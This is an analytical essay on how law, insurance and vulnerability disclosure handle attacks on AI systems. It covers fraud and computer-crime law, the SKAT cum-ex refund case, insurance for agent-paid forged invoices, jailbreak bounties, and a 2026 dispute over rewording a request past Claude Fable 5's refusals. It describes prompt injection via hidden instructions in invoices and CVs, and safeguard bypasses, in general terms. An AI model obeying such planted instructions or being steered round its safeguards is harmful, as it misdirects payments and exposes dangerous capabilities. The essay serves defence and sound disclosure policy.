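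Hiding an instruction in a CV is harder to prosecute than hiding one in an email to steal files. The applicant obtains no information, so the access offence doesn't apply. A false score arguably impairs the integrity of the recruiter's data, but a court might decide that the system still works and has only reached a bad conclusion.

A forger who sends the forged invoice through the company's invoice channel doesn't commit the access or fraud offences in computer crime law, even if the agent pays a large sum, because nobody has accessed a computer without authorization. Berris notes that prosecutors can charge wire fraud when electronic fraud involves no unauthorized access.

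Entering a meaningless string of characters is the best evidence of intent, but it doesn't settle whether the user had permission. A user who only gets a forbidden answer this way has obtained it from a model they were allowed to question. The access offence becomes much more plausible if the string gets a classifier to release another customer's data, because the user was never allowed to access that data.

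The honest rewording is the weakest case for prosecution under either country's law. A user who asks Claude to repair some code has permission to ask, and doesn't lie or damage anything. Under the British Act, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the user knew the access was unauthorized. That would be hard, because even Anthropic and Moussouris disagreed about whether the model had done anything wrong.

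## Fraud and insurance when the one deceived is a machine

Computer crime law mostly doesn't cover a forger who sends a false invoice to a company's AI agent, so a prosecutor would turn to fraud law. But fraud law developed around people lying to other people, and lawyers in several countries doubted that anyone could commit fraud against a machine.

### The old rule and the ways round it

The older English offences required deception, which courts understood as getting a person to believe something false. A vending machine has no beliefs, so someone who puts a worthless disc in it hasn't deceived it. German law had the same gap because its ordinary fraud offence, section 263 of the Criminal Code, requires the offender to cause or maintain an error, which German lawyers take to mean a mistaken belief in a human mind.

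Theft law sometimes covered cases that fraud law didn't. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), an Australian who had closed his bank account used his old card to take $200 from a cash machine that was offline and couldn't check the account. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny, holding that the bank hadn't agreed to let him take the money just because it had programmed the machine to pay out when offline. Theft law is harder to apply to an electronic transfer, because nobody carries anything away.

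In England, the *Fraud Act 2006* removed the requirement that someone be deceived. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to the risk of one. The offender doesn't have to gain anything. Subsection 5 allows a court to treat a representation as made if someone submits it to a system or device that handles communications, even if no human takes part.

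The official notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had thought the subsection unnecessary, while accepting that it was unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. An agent that reads invoices is plainly a system designed to respond to communications. Someone who dishonestly sends it a false invoice to get money therefore commits the offence even if the agent refuses to pay, and the court doesn't have to decide whether a model has beliefs.

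Germany kept its ordinary fraud offence and added a separate offence of computer fraud, section 263a, in 1986. It punishes someone who seeks an unlawful financial benefit and damages another's assets by influencing the result of a data processing operation. The offender can do this by configuring a program incorrectly, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authorization, or influencing the process in some other unauthorized way. The maximum sentence is normally five years, as for ordinary fraud.

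The forged invoice fits both laws, since it is both a false representation and incorrect data. The meaningless string is harder to fit into the English offence because it represents nothing. If it makes an agent pay out money, it seems to be an unauthorized influence on data processing under the German section 263a. But German courts often interpret that section by analogy with ordinary fraud. When someone has used data without authorization, they ask whether the same conduct would have deceived a person. If they applied that test to the string, the prosecution would probably fail, because a meaningless string would not deceive a clerk into paying.

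A bare hidden command to pay falls somewhere in between. The English offence covers implied representations, so a prosecutor could argue that the command implies its sender is entitled to give it.

Neither offence covers most jailbreaks. The Fraud Act counts only gains and losses of money or other property, and section 263a requires damage to someone's assets. An impostor who claims to be a doctor and gets an answer about a drug has usually gained only information. The honest rewording contains no false statement.

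American prosecutors can avoid the old rule in a different way. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the federal fraud statutes, including the wire fraud statute, don't require proof that the victim relied on the lie. The lie only has to be material, meaning it would naturally tend to influence the decision.

None of this gets the victim's money back. A company that sues for deceit in England still has to prove that the lie influenced it, which is difficult if no human at the company read the lie.

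### Denmark's 4,170 refunds

Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, failed to prove this in a case worth about £1.4 billion. In *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), the High Court in London considered 4,170 tax refund claims that SKAT had paid between 2012 and 2015. According to the Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025), SKAT named 106 defendants, and the main trial, against 56 of them, took 138 days.

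Danish companies withheld 27% of each dividend as tax. Some foreign investors, such as American pension funds, could claim this tax back under treaties. Sanjay Shah, who founded Solo Capital, and several others organized "cum-ex" trades. In these trades, the parties agreed a sale of shares by the day a company declared its dividend, but completed it only after the date that determined which shareholders the company would pay. The buyer received a compensation payment in place of the dividend. The company hadn't withheld tax from that payment, but an agent then asked SKAT for a refund. None of the 4,170 claims was valid under Danish law.

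To make a claim, an agent sent SKAT a completed form and a note recording a payment related to a dividend. The note came from a custodian, a firm that holds shares for investors. A clerk named Sven Nielsen personally processed well over 90% of the claims that arrived this way. He checked that the figures were consistent and that the paperwork on tax status and authority was there, then entered the claim into a computer system for payment. By 2015 he was processing 70 to 80 claims a day. The High Court found that his job did not include considering what the documents said about the claimant's right to a refund. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Dechert, calls SKAT's system "largely automated", which is a loose description given how much of the processing Nielsen did himself.

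SKAT argued that the documents conveyed, among other things, that the claimants had owned the shares, received dividends and paid tax on them. The judge, Andrew Baker, held that the required documents did not make the statements SKAT alleged. Three of the four agents may have stated falsely in their cover letters that tax had been withheld, but SKAT didn't require cover letters, and Nielsen ignored them.

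The judge concluded that the defendants had exploited SKAT's system without deceiving it, and described SKAT's controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". In a television interview, Shah had compared the system to a sign in the street reading "please help yourself".

Dechert draws too broad a lesson when it says that the inadequacy of an automated system "will be fatal" to a claim of this kind. The judge said that a fraudster can't escape liability by arguing that the victim should have noticed. SKAT lost because the statements it complained of had no effect on whether it paid. The judge still found that Shah had been dishonest in various ways, and didn't believe his evidence that he had thought the claims were valid.

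Courts elsewhere reached different results. A Danish court sentenced Shah to 12 years in prison, and he appealed. A New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against some of the others involved. The English judge treated those decisions as irrelevant because he had to apply English law to the evidence in front of him.

SKAT called the English ruling fundamentally flawed, according to Hedgeweek's *Danish tax authority loses $1.9bn London cum-x tax fraud case*. Baker refused permission to appeal, but the Court of Appeal granted it in January 2026 and will hear the case in March 2027.

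### What systemic reliance requires

Baker accepted that a claimant can rely on a statement even if no human thinks about it, which he called systemic reliance. He gave the example of an online application form that rejects anyone who leaves a certain box unticked. If ticking the box amounts to making a statement, that statement induces the computer to accept the application. The designers relied on the statement in advance by building the system to act on it, and each application completes that reliance.

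The same applies to a clerk who only checks that the boxes are ticked. The clerk's understanding of the form doesn't matter if it doesn't affect the result. A child who ticks a box saying they are an adult may not have deceived the website in any ordinary sense, but on this reasoning the website's owner can still have relied on the child's statement.

To establish systemic reliance on a false statement, a claimant has to prove that:

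- the input made the alleged statement, as a reasonable reader would understand it, and the statement was false;
- the people responsible for the system designed it to act on that input because they took it to make that statement; and
- the system would not have produced the same result without the statement.

For deceit, the claimant must also prove that whoever was responsible for the statement knew it was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant it to be acted on.

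A claimant doesn't always need direct evidence of what the designers thought. If a false statement was likely to influence a decision, English courts presume that it did, and the presumption is stronger if the statement was fraudulent. SKAT relied on this presumption and called no witness who could explain how its system had been designed. Baker thought such people must exist and counted their absence against SKAT.

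The evidence that did come out suggested that SKAT knew it wasn't receiving the information it needed. In 2006 a French company claimed a refund of more than half the tax on a Danish telecommunications company's dividend, although another shareholder reportedly owned 88.2% of the shares. Officials recognized that the usual paperwork couldn't show whether a claimant was entitled to a refund. SKAT obtained more documents and paid the claim, and later simplified its form. In 2012 an official wrote, "I dare not quantify our losses from reimbursement to unjustified refund applications". On the disputed claims, SKAT eventually paid refunds equal to 75% of the total tax on Carlsberg's 2015 dividend. Baker thought this would have been impossible if SKAT had really been checking who owned the shares.

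In *High Court dismisses claim by Danish tax authority*, Clarke expects the ruling to influence future cases in which AI systems make financial decisions. It probably will, but Baker had already rejected SKAT's claims on narrower grounds, so his account of systemic reliance wasn't strictly necessary to the result. The Court of Appeal could also change it.

### An agent that pays after a false story

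Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent decide on refunds. A customer falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent refunds the price.

If the agent pays every request that has an order number, the shop is in much the same position as SKAT, because the story made no difference. If the shop has told the agent to refund customers who report damage, its position is much better, because the instruction shows that the shop wanted the report for its information about the goods.

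Baker's reasoning is harder to apply if the shop tells the agent to use its judgement, since nobody at the shop anticipated this particular story. His examples are systems that respond in a routine way to a required input. But a shop gives an agent discretion because it expects the agent to act on what customers say. Treating that expectation as reliance in advance would be a fairly small extension of the ruling.

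Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which trading software had made deals at prices far from normal. The court decided whether one side had known of a mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That made sense because the software always gave the same response to the same input. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so its developer's state of mind reveals less about any single decision.

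In one respect, a language model relies on a statement more plausibly than SKAT did, because it would have read the cover letters. Baker found that SKAT would have paid even if the letters had disclosed that the client had received compensation instead of a dividend. An agent told that the lamp arrived intact may well refuse the refund. In the scam experiments, false stories got agents to make unauthorized transfers.

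However, proving that a message influenced the agent doesn't prove that the false statement in it did. In the persuasion experiments, supposedly neutral wording could change a model's answer as much as the persuasion did. The agent may have responded instead to the customer's polite tone or the length of the complaint.

The shop could test this by running the agent again on the same message without the claim of damage. It shouldn't replace the claim with an admission that the lamp is fine. SKAT had argued that Nielsen would have rejected the claims if he had known the truth, but Baker said the relevant question was what would have happened if nobody had made the statement.

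Because a model's answers vary, the shop would need to run the test many times. Suppose the agent pays in 92 of 100 runs with the claim and 15 of 100 without it. At most 15 of the 92 payments would have happened anyway, so at least 77 of them, or 84%, depended on the claim. That should satisfy a civil court, whose standard is "more likely than not". If the agent instead pays in 80 of the 100 runs without the claim, the test shows only that at least 12 of the 92 payments, or 13%, depended on it. The shop would then need other evidence.

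Nobody could have tested Nielsen like this. But the test works only if the shop has kept everything the agent read and can still use the same version of the model. Any reasoning the agent wrote down before paying is weaker evidence. It matters only if it affected the result, as with a clerk's private thoughts about a form.

Dechert warns that companies will struggle to prove reliance if they use "black box" systems they can't explain. That is a good reason to keep records, but the problem may be smaller than it sounds. Baker asked why people had set up the process as they did. A shop could answer that with its written instructions and test results, without knowing how the model's internal calculations work. This may be harder for a shop that bought its agent, because the supplier has much of the evidence about the design.

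A customer who hides a command to approve the refund is harder to sue for deceit, because the command contains no statement about the lamp. The shop could argue that the command implied it came from the shop. But Baker was sceptical of SKAT's case partly because lawyers seemed to have constructed it afterwards from what the documents might be said to imply. If the customer used a meaningless string, there would be no statement to rely on, and the shop would need a claim that didn't depend on having been misled.

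### Two kinds of cover

Fraudsters often can't be found or have already spent the money, so a defrauded company usually turns to its insurer. The insurer looks at how the policy defines each kind of loss, whatever security specialists call the attack. But these definitions draw much the same distinction between hacking and social engineering.

Computer fraud cover is usually part of a crime policy. A common version pays for money lost directly because someone used a computer to transfer it fraudulently. Other versions require unauthorized access to the company's systems, or the fraudulent entry or alteration of data. In the typical case, a thief breaks into a payment system and sends money to their own account.

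Social engineering cover pays when an employee willingly sends money to someone posing as a supplier or an executive. Insurers often sell it as an addition to a crime policy, with a much lower limit, such as $100,000 or $250,000. They may refuse to pay if the employee didn't confirm the request by telephone.

Before social engineering cover became common, companies that lost money to fraudulent emails claimed under their computer fraud cover. American courts disagreed about whether that cover applied.

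In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a caller claiming to represent a supplier asked the oil company Apache to change the supplier's bank details. Apache asked for the request on letterhead, which arrived attached to an email from a false address. An employee called the number on the letter to verify the request, and Apache sent about $7 million to the fraudsters, some of which it recovered. Apache's insurance policy covered losses "resulting directly from the use of any computer" to fraudulently cause a transfer. A federal appeals court ruled for the insurer, holding that the email was incidental to a payment Apache itself had authorized.

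Two other federal appeals courts decided for the policyholder within a week of each other in July 2018. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance*, employees of a software company sent about $4.8 million abroad after receiving emails that appeared to come from its president. The sender had used code that made the company's email system display the president's name and photograph. The court held that this was a fraudulent entry of data into a computer system, and that the employees' role in the payment didn't break the chain of causation.

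In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*, a manufacturer paid about $834,000 to someone impersonating a Chinese supplier by email. The insurer argued that computer fraud meant hacking. The court disagreed because the policy didn't define it that way, and said the insurer could have written a narrower policy.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in policy wording and state law. But the policies in *Apache* and *American Tooling* had very similar wording, so the courts also disagreed about how directly a computer must cause a loss.

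All three cases involved deceived employees, but in *Interactive Communications v. Great American* (2018) the target was a machine. Callers exploited an error in an automated telephone system to load the same credit onto debit cards several times, which cost the company $11.4 million. A federal appeals court accepted that the callers had used a computer, although they had only made phone calls. The company still lost its insurance claim, because the money left its control only later, when the cardholders' purchases were paid for. That problem would not arise if an AI agent paid a fraudster immediately.

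### Why prompt injection can fall between them

Suppose an email with hidden instructions gets a company's AI agent to send money to a stranger. If the policy's computer fraud cover requires unauthorized access, the insurer can argue that anyone may email the company and that the agent was allowed to make payments. If the social engineering cover requires a deceived employee, the insurer can argue that no employee read the email. Both arguments may be correct, in which case the company would recover nothing under either cover.

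A policyholder would do better under broader wording, such as the clause in *American Tooling*, which doesn't mention unauthorized access. An email that makes an agent pay seems to be a use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer. The reasoning in *Apache* is also less of an obstacle, because no employee authorized the payment, although an insurer could argue that the company authorized it in advance by giving the agent access to its bank account.

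Zhu (2026) makes the same point about access more generally in *Insurance of Agentic AI*. Prompt injection and other failures of AI agents can cause serious losses without the network breach or intrusion that insurers traditionally look for in a cyber claim.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of the market. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged whether the product covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or did not visibly address it.

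| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No visible position | 969 | – |

These figures may overstate how much insurers cover. Leung and colleagues worked mainly from public material such as product pages, official filings and press reports, not from the contracts that companies sign. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer advertised cover for it, and they describe their total as an upper bound. Their example of an unclear position is whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" under a cyber policy.

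Leung and colleagues also found that some insurers sell policies that expressly cover failures of AI agents, while others are adding exclusions for AI to their older policies. They consider whether prompt injection claims will move to the new AI policies, but think it more likely that most will remain cyber claims for now, with AI policies covering the rest. They say the move is worth tracking but do not predict it, and leave it to future court decisions and claims to test.

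### A $900,000 loss

In a hypothetical case, a company has a crime policy with a limit of $1 million for computer fraud and $100,000 for social engineering, and no deductible. Its AI agent reads a forged invoice containing a hidden instruction to use a new bank account, and pays $900,000 to a criminal.

| How the loss is classified | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | $900,000 | $0 |
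| Social engineering | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Neither | $0 | $900,000 |

The company therefore has good reason to call the attack hacking and emphasize the hidden instruction. The insurer will emphasize the forged invoice and may point out that AI companies themselves describe prompt injection as social engineering. That description shouldn't decide the claim if the policy has its own definition, but it could influence a judge who finds the definition ambiguous.

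The uncertainty also affects what the two sides would accept as a settlement. If they thought there was a 40% chance that a court would call the loss computer fraud, a 30% chance that it would call it social engineering and a 30% chance that it would call it neither, the claim would be worth an average of $390,000 before legal costs, less than half the loss.

A safety measure could also reduce the insurance payout. Suppose the agent had asked a manager to confirm the payment, as OpenAI's agent does before a purchase, and the manager had looked at the invoice and clicked "approve". An employee would then have been deceived into authorizing the transfer, which is what social engineering cover describes. The confirmation might have stopped the fraud, but if it didn't, it could cut the payout from $900,000 to $100,000.

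A company can reduce this risk by asking its insurer to state in the policy how it will treat payments made by an AI agent. Zhu recommends explicit rules for dividing a loss that has several causes, which would suit an invoice that contains both a lie and a command. Without such a rule, the company could ask for the same limit under both clauses, so the classification would matter much less.

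## Whether a jailbreak is a flaw to be reported

A company whose AI agent pays forged invoices would rather learn of the weakness from a researcher than by losing money. Software makers have a long-established process for handling such reports, and AI companies have copied parts of it. Whether that process suits jailbreaks depends partly on whether a jailbreak is a flaw. In June 2026, a disagreement over this question took one of the leading AI models offline for more than two weeks.

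### The routine for software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally reports it privately to the maker, then keeps quiet for an agreed period, often a few months, while the maker repairs it. They then publish the flaw so that customers know to install the repair and other programmers can avoid the mistake. If the maker does nothing, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to act quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call this arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can tell them all at once. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988.

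Severity scores help makers decide what to repair first. The most common system, CVSS, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors like how easily an attacker can use it and how much data it exposes. Many companies also pay a bounty for reports, usually more for severe flaws, partly to compete with criminals who would buy the same information.

Private reporting is the practice that carries over most easily to jailbreaks. A prompt that extracts instructions for a weapon is dangerous if made public, and the developer can usually do something about it. But researchers often have nowhere to send it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with evidence of a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide variety of harmful requests. The evidence included redacted guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

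Jailbreaks are harder to repair than software flaws. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the attack no longer works. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train a classifier to recognize it, but this lowers the attack's success rate without removing the underlying weakness, and the classifier may block harmless requests too.

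One reason Google gives for keeping jailbreaks out of its bounty program is that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both claims could be true, since blocking a known technique is much easier than making a model impossible to manipulate. A private report is worth making if it leads the developer to block the technique it describes.

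Customers of a model that runs on the developer's computers have no repair to install, so that reason for publishing a jailbreak doesn't apply. Publication still matters to other developers, whose models may be vulnerable to the same prompt. Because there is no complete fix, a developer can always say it needs more time, which seems a good argument for a fixed publication deadline. Current rules restrict disclosure instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the confidentiality terms of Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, which forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

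They propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a deadline passes. They would also let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, which seems a sensible adaptation because a prompt that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process, though taking part is voluntary for developers.

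### What the companies pay for

Whether a bug bounty program covers an attack mostly depends on who the attack harms. If a planted email makes an assistant leak its owner's files, companies treat the report much like any other security report, but they often don't if a user gets a chatbot to write something forbidden.

Under the rules for AI products it announced in October 2025, Google rewards reports of attacks that steal another person's data or take harmful actions in their account, including attacks by indirect prompt injection. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and Google directs people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" but had no way to describe the method behind it, and they got no acknowledgement.

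Microsoft makes a similar distinction. Its bug bounty for AI assistants, which began with Bing in 2023, has excluded prompt injection whose results only the attacker sees. EchoLeak exposed other people's data, so Microsoft fixed it and gave it a CVE number.

OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injections that expose users' data, and it also runs a bounty for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has a similar bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks. It has also published security advisories about flaws in Claude Code that an attacker could trigger by getting untrusted text into the conversation.

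In the summer of 2026 Anthropic added a much more open program for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers about it. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why the cyber program is more open than the one for weapons. The timing supports them, since Anthropic announced the cyber program on the day the government let Fable 5 return. But secrecy is easier to justify for weapons, because software can be patched against a cyberattack and people can't be protected from a chemical attack in the same way.

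Asking who gets hurt is a poor test for jailbreaks involving weapons. A user who extracts a recipe for a nerve agent does not break into anyone's account but may do far more harm than one who reads a stranger's email. That is presumably why OpenAI and Anthropic made an exception.

A company may exclude jailbreaks from its bounty program and still consider them flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks under "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws". Google therefore takes part in an arrangement among developers that treats jailbreaks as flaws, although it excludes them from its public bounty program.

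### "Fix this code"

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon then tested the safeguards. Anthropic privately showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for reporting vulnerabilities and created Microsoft's first bounty program. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues". They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

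On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration about its findings. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

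At about 5:30 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls. It barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

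On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

#### The government's case

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the controls would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

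This case is stronger than many security experts allowed. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep that ability from the public, and a bypass within days of release might mean that others would soon follow. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation says the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

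The response was still very broad, given that nobody had settled how severe the finding was. It shut out allies and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it gave the company hours, when software makers usually get weeks. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the response, given the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The administration and the company were already fighting over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

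#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Anthropic explains the refusal by what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless to make it less likely that a dangerous one gets through. It had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets such a probably harmless request through has evaded a safeguard without reaching anything it exists to protect.

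The tests are good evidence that Amazon's results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. The researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find. Asking Fable 5 to fix unfamiliar code might have revealed a vulnerability that only Fable 5 could find, and reproducing Amazon's results on other models wouldn't show that.

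Anthropic's account also changed. Axios reported that during the talks, the company's officials said the finding did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Amazon had found "a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards", and classed the jailbreaks reported so far as minor.

#### Moussouris's case

Moussouris, who wasn't being paid by Anthropic, thought there was nothing to grade because no bypass had occurred. The researchers had asked the model to repair code, explain why the repair mattered and write tests to confirm that it worked, all of which defenders need a model to do. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris notes that the signers hadn't read the paper.

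She also predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defence. She was right about the trade-off, but overstated how hard the behaviour would be to block. Within two weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

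### A dispute over the definition

The parties agreed on most of what had happened. The researchers typed a plain request that any programmer might make, without claiming to be security testers, inventing an employer or hiding an instruction in a file. People disagreed only when they had to describe what the researchers had done to the model.

The government was right if a jailbreak is any wording that gets a model to do something it has just refused. But if a jailbreak has to produce something the developer seriously wanted to prevent, Anthropic conceded too much by calling the incident a minor jailbreak. Moussouris went further by asking what the model should do for defenders, regardless of what its classifiers had blocked.

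A few days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic considers fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities benign, and says any block on that work is likely to be a mistake. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers often allow and often block. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expects to block.

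Amazon's exercise included all three. The repairs support Moussouris, and the vulnerabilities support Anthropic's picture of a safety margin. The demonstration of an exploit supports the government, at least on the wording of the list, which makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. But even the demonstration is ambiguous, because testing a repair may require attempting the attack, so Anthropic can see an exploit in the same script that Moussouris sees as a patch test.

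The case would have been easier to judge if the researchers had lied to the model, for example by claiming they were authorized to test a bank's systems. Everyone could then have agreed that they had tricked it, even if its answer was harmless. Without a lie, people could only argue about how bad the model's output was.

### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

The episode led to two proposals for measuring severity. CNAS suggested four axes on 26 June. On 30 June, Anthropic announced four criteria that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published a draft scoring system within days.

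| What is being measured | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much dangerous ability the attacker gains | Capability gain, compared with tools already available | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works for | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How much effort and skill an attack takes, once the technique is known | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How easily people can get hold of the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion, which also covers how many people can reproduce it |
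| Whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long agent task | No separate axis | Depth |

Anthropic adds up a jailbreak's points on its four criteria to place it on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has five levels and runs from CJS-0, for a jailbreak of no severity, up to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing abilities gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

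CNAS wants two federal bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Its proposal has no points or levels. Responses would range from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. Trying the prompt on other models would have been especially useful in June, because that comparison became Anthropic's main defence.

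#### Two of the test cases

The honest rewording scores CJS-0 if Anthropic's test results are right, because weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report. Its other features look alarming, since anyone can type "fix this code" and newspapers had printed the phrase within days. On the CNAS axes, the rewording would be low on unlocks and very high on diffusion. CNAS gives no rule for combining the two, so an official could still find it serious. An assessor using Anthropic's scale could also raise the level if the technique turned out to work on harder code.

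Now suppose that someone computes a meaningless string that gets Fable 5 to help with many kinds of cyberattack, beyond what any other available model can do. It would score high on capability gain and breadth. It would also score high on ease of weaponization, because an attacker who had the string might only need to paste it. Its discoverability score could be zero if finding it took months of specialist work and a trusted researcher kept it confidential, but would be the maximum if someone posted it online. Publishing the string therefore makes it more severe, which is the usual argument for private reporting.

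This string would rank high on two of the CNAS axes, unlocks and (within cyber offence) universality. Its depth would depend on whether it kept working through a long agent task, and its diffusion would start low.

Neither scale depends on whether the user lied or broke through a barrier, so people who disagree about whether jailbreaking is social engineering or hacking can use both. For the same reason, neither scale can be used to decide whether something was a jailbreak. An official who thinks that "fix this code" bypassed a safeguard and an expert who thinks it didn't could both rate it CJS-0.

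Anthropic's scale is also limited to cybersecurity. The company puts ordinary fraud and scams outside the scope of these classifiers, so a forged invoice wouldn't get a score. It doesn't consider revealing a system prompt a cybersecurity risk either, and it publishes Claude's. OpenEvidence, by contrast, sued over an attempt to obtain a system prompt.

#### A score that depends on everyone else

In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that was disclosed in December 2021 and affected widely used software. If no other tool could have found it at the time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

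This is a reasonable way to decide how urgently to respond, since attackers don't need a jailbreak to get what is already available. But it is an odd way to decide whether a safeguard is defective, because jailbreaks of a developer's model count as less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the developer has fixed nothing.

Comparison with other models helps explain why the government singled out Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Those models were not necessarily harder to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organization FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI did not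 break the safeguards of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found that an attacker could break those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300. It published these results in late July, so they are little evidence of how hard Fable 5 was to jailbreak before Anthropic added the new classifier.

Who scores the reports may matter as much as the criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's framework but object to developers scoring reports about their own models, since a developer that boasts of withstanding attacks has a reason to play down a successful one. They want published scoring rules, appeals to an independent expert and, eventually, an outside organization that receives and scores all reports. CNAS would have the government do the scoring, though the government had its own incentives in June.

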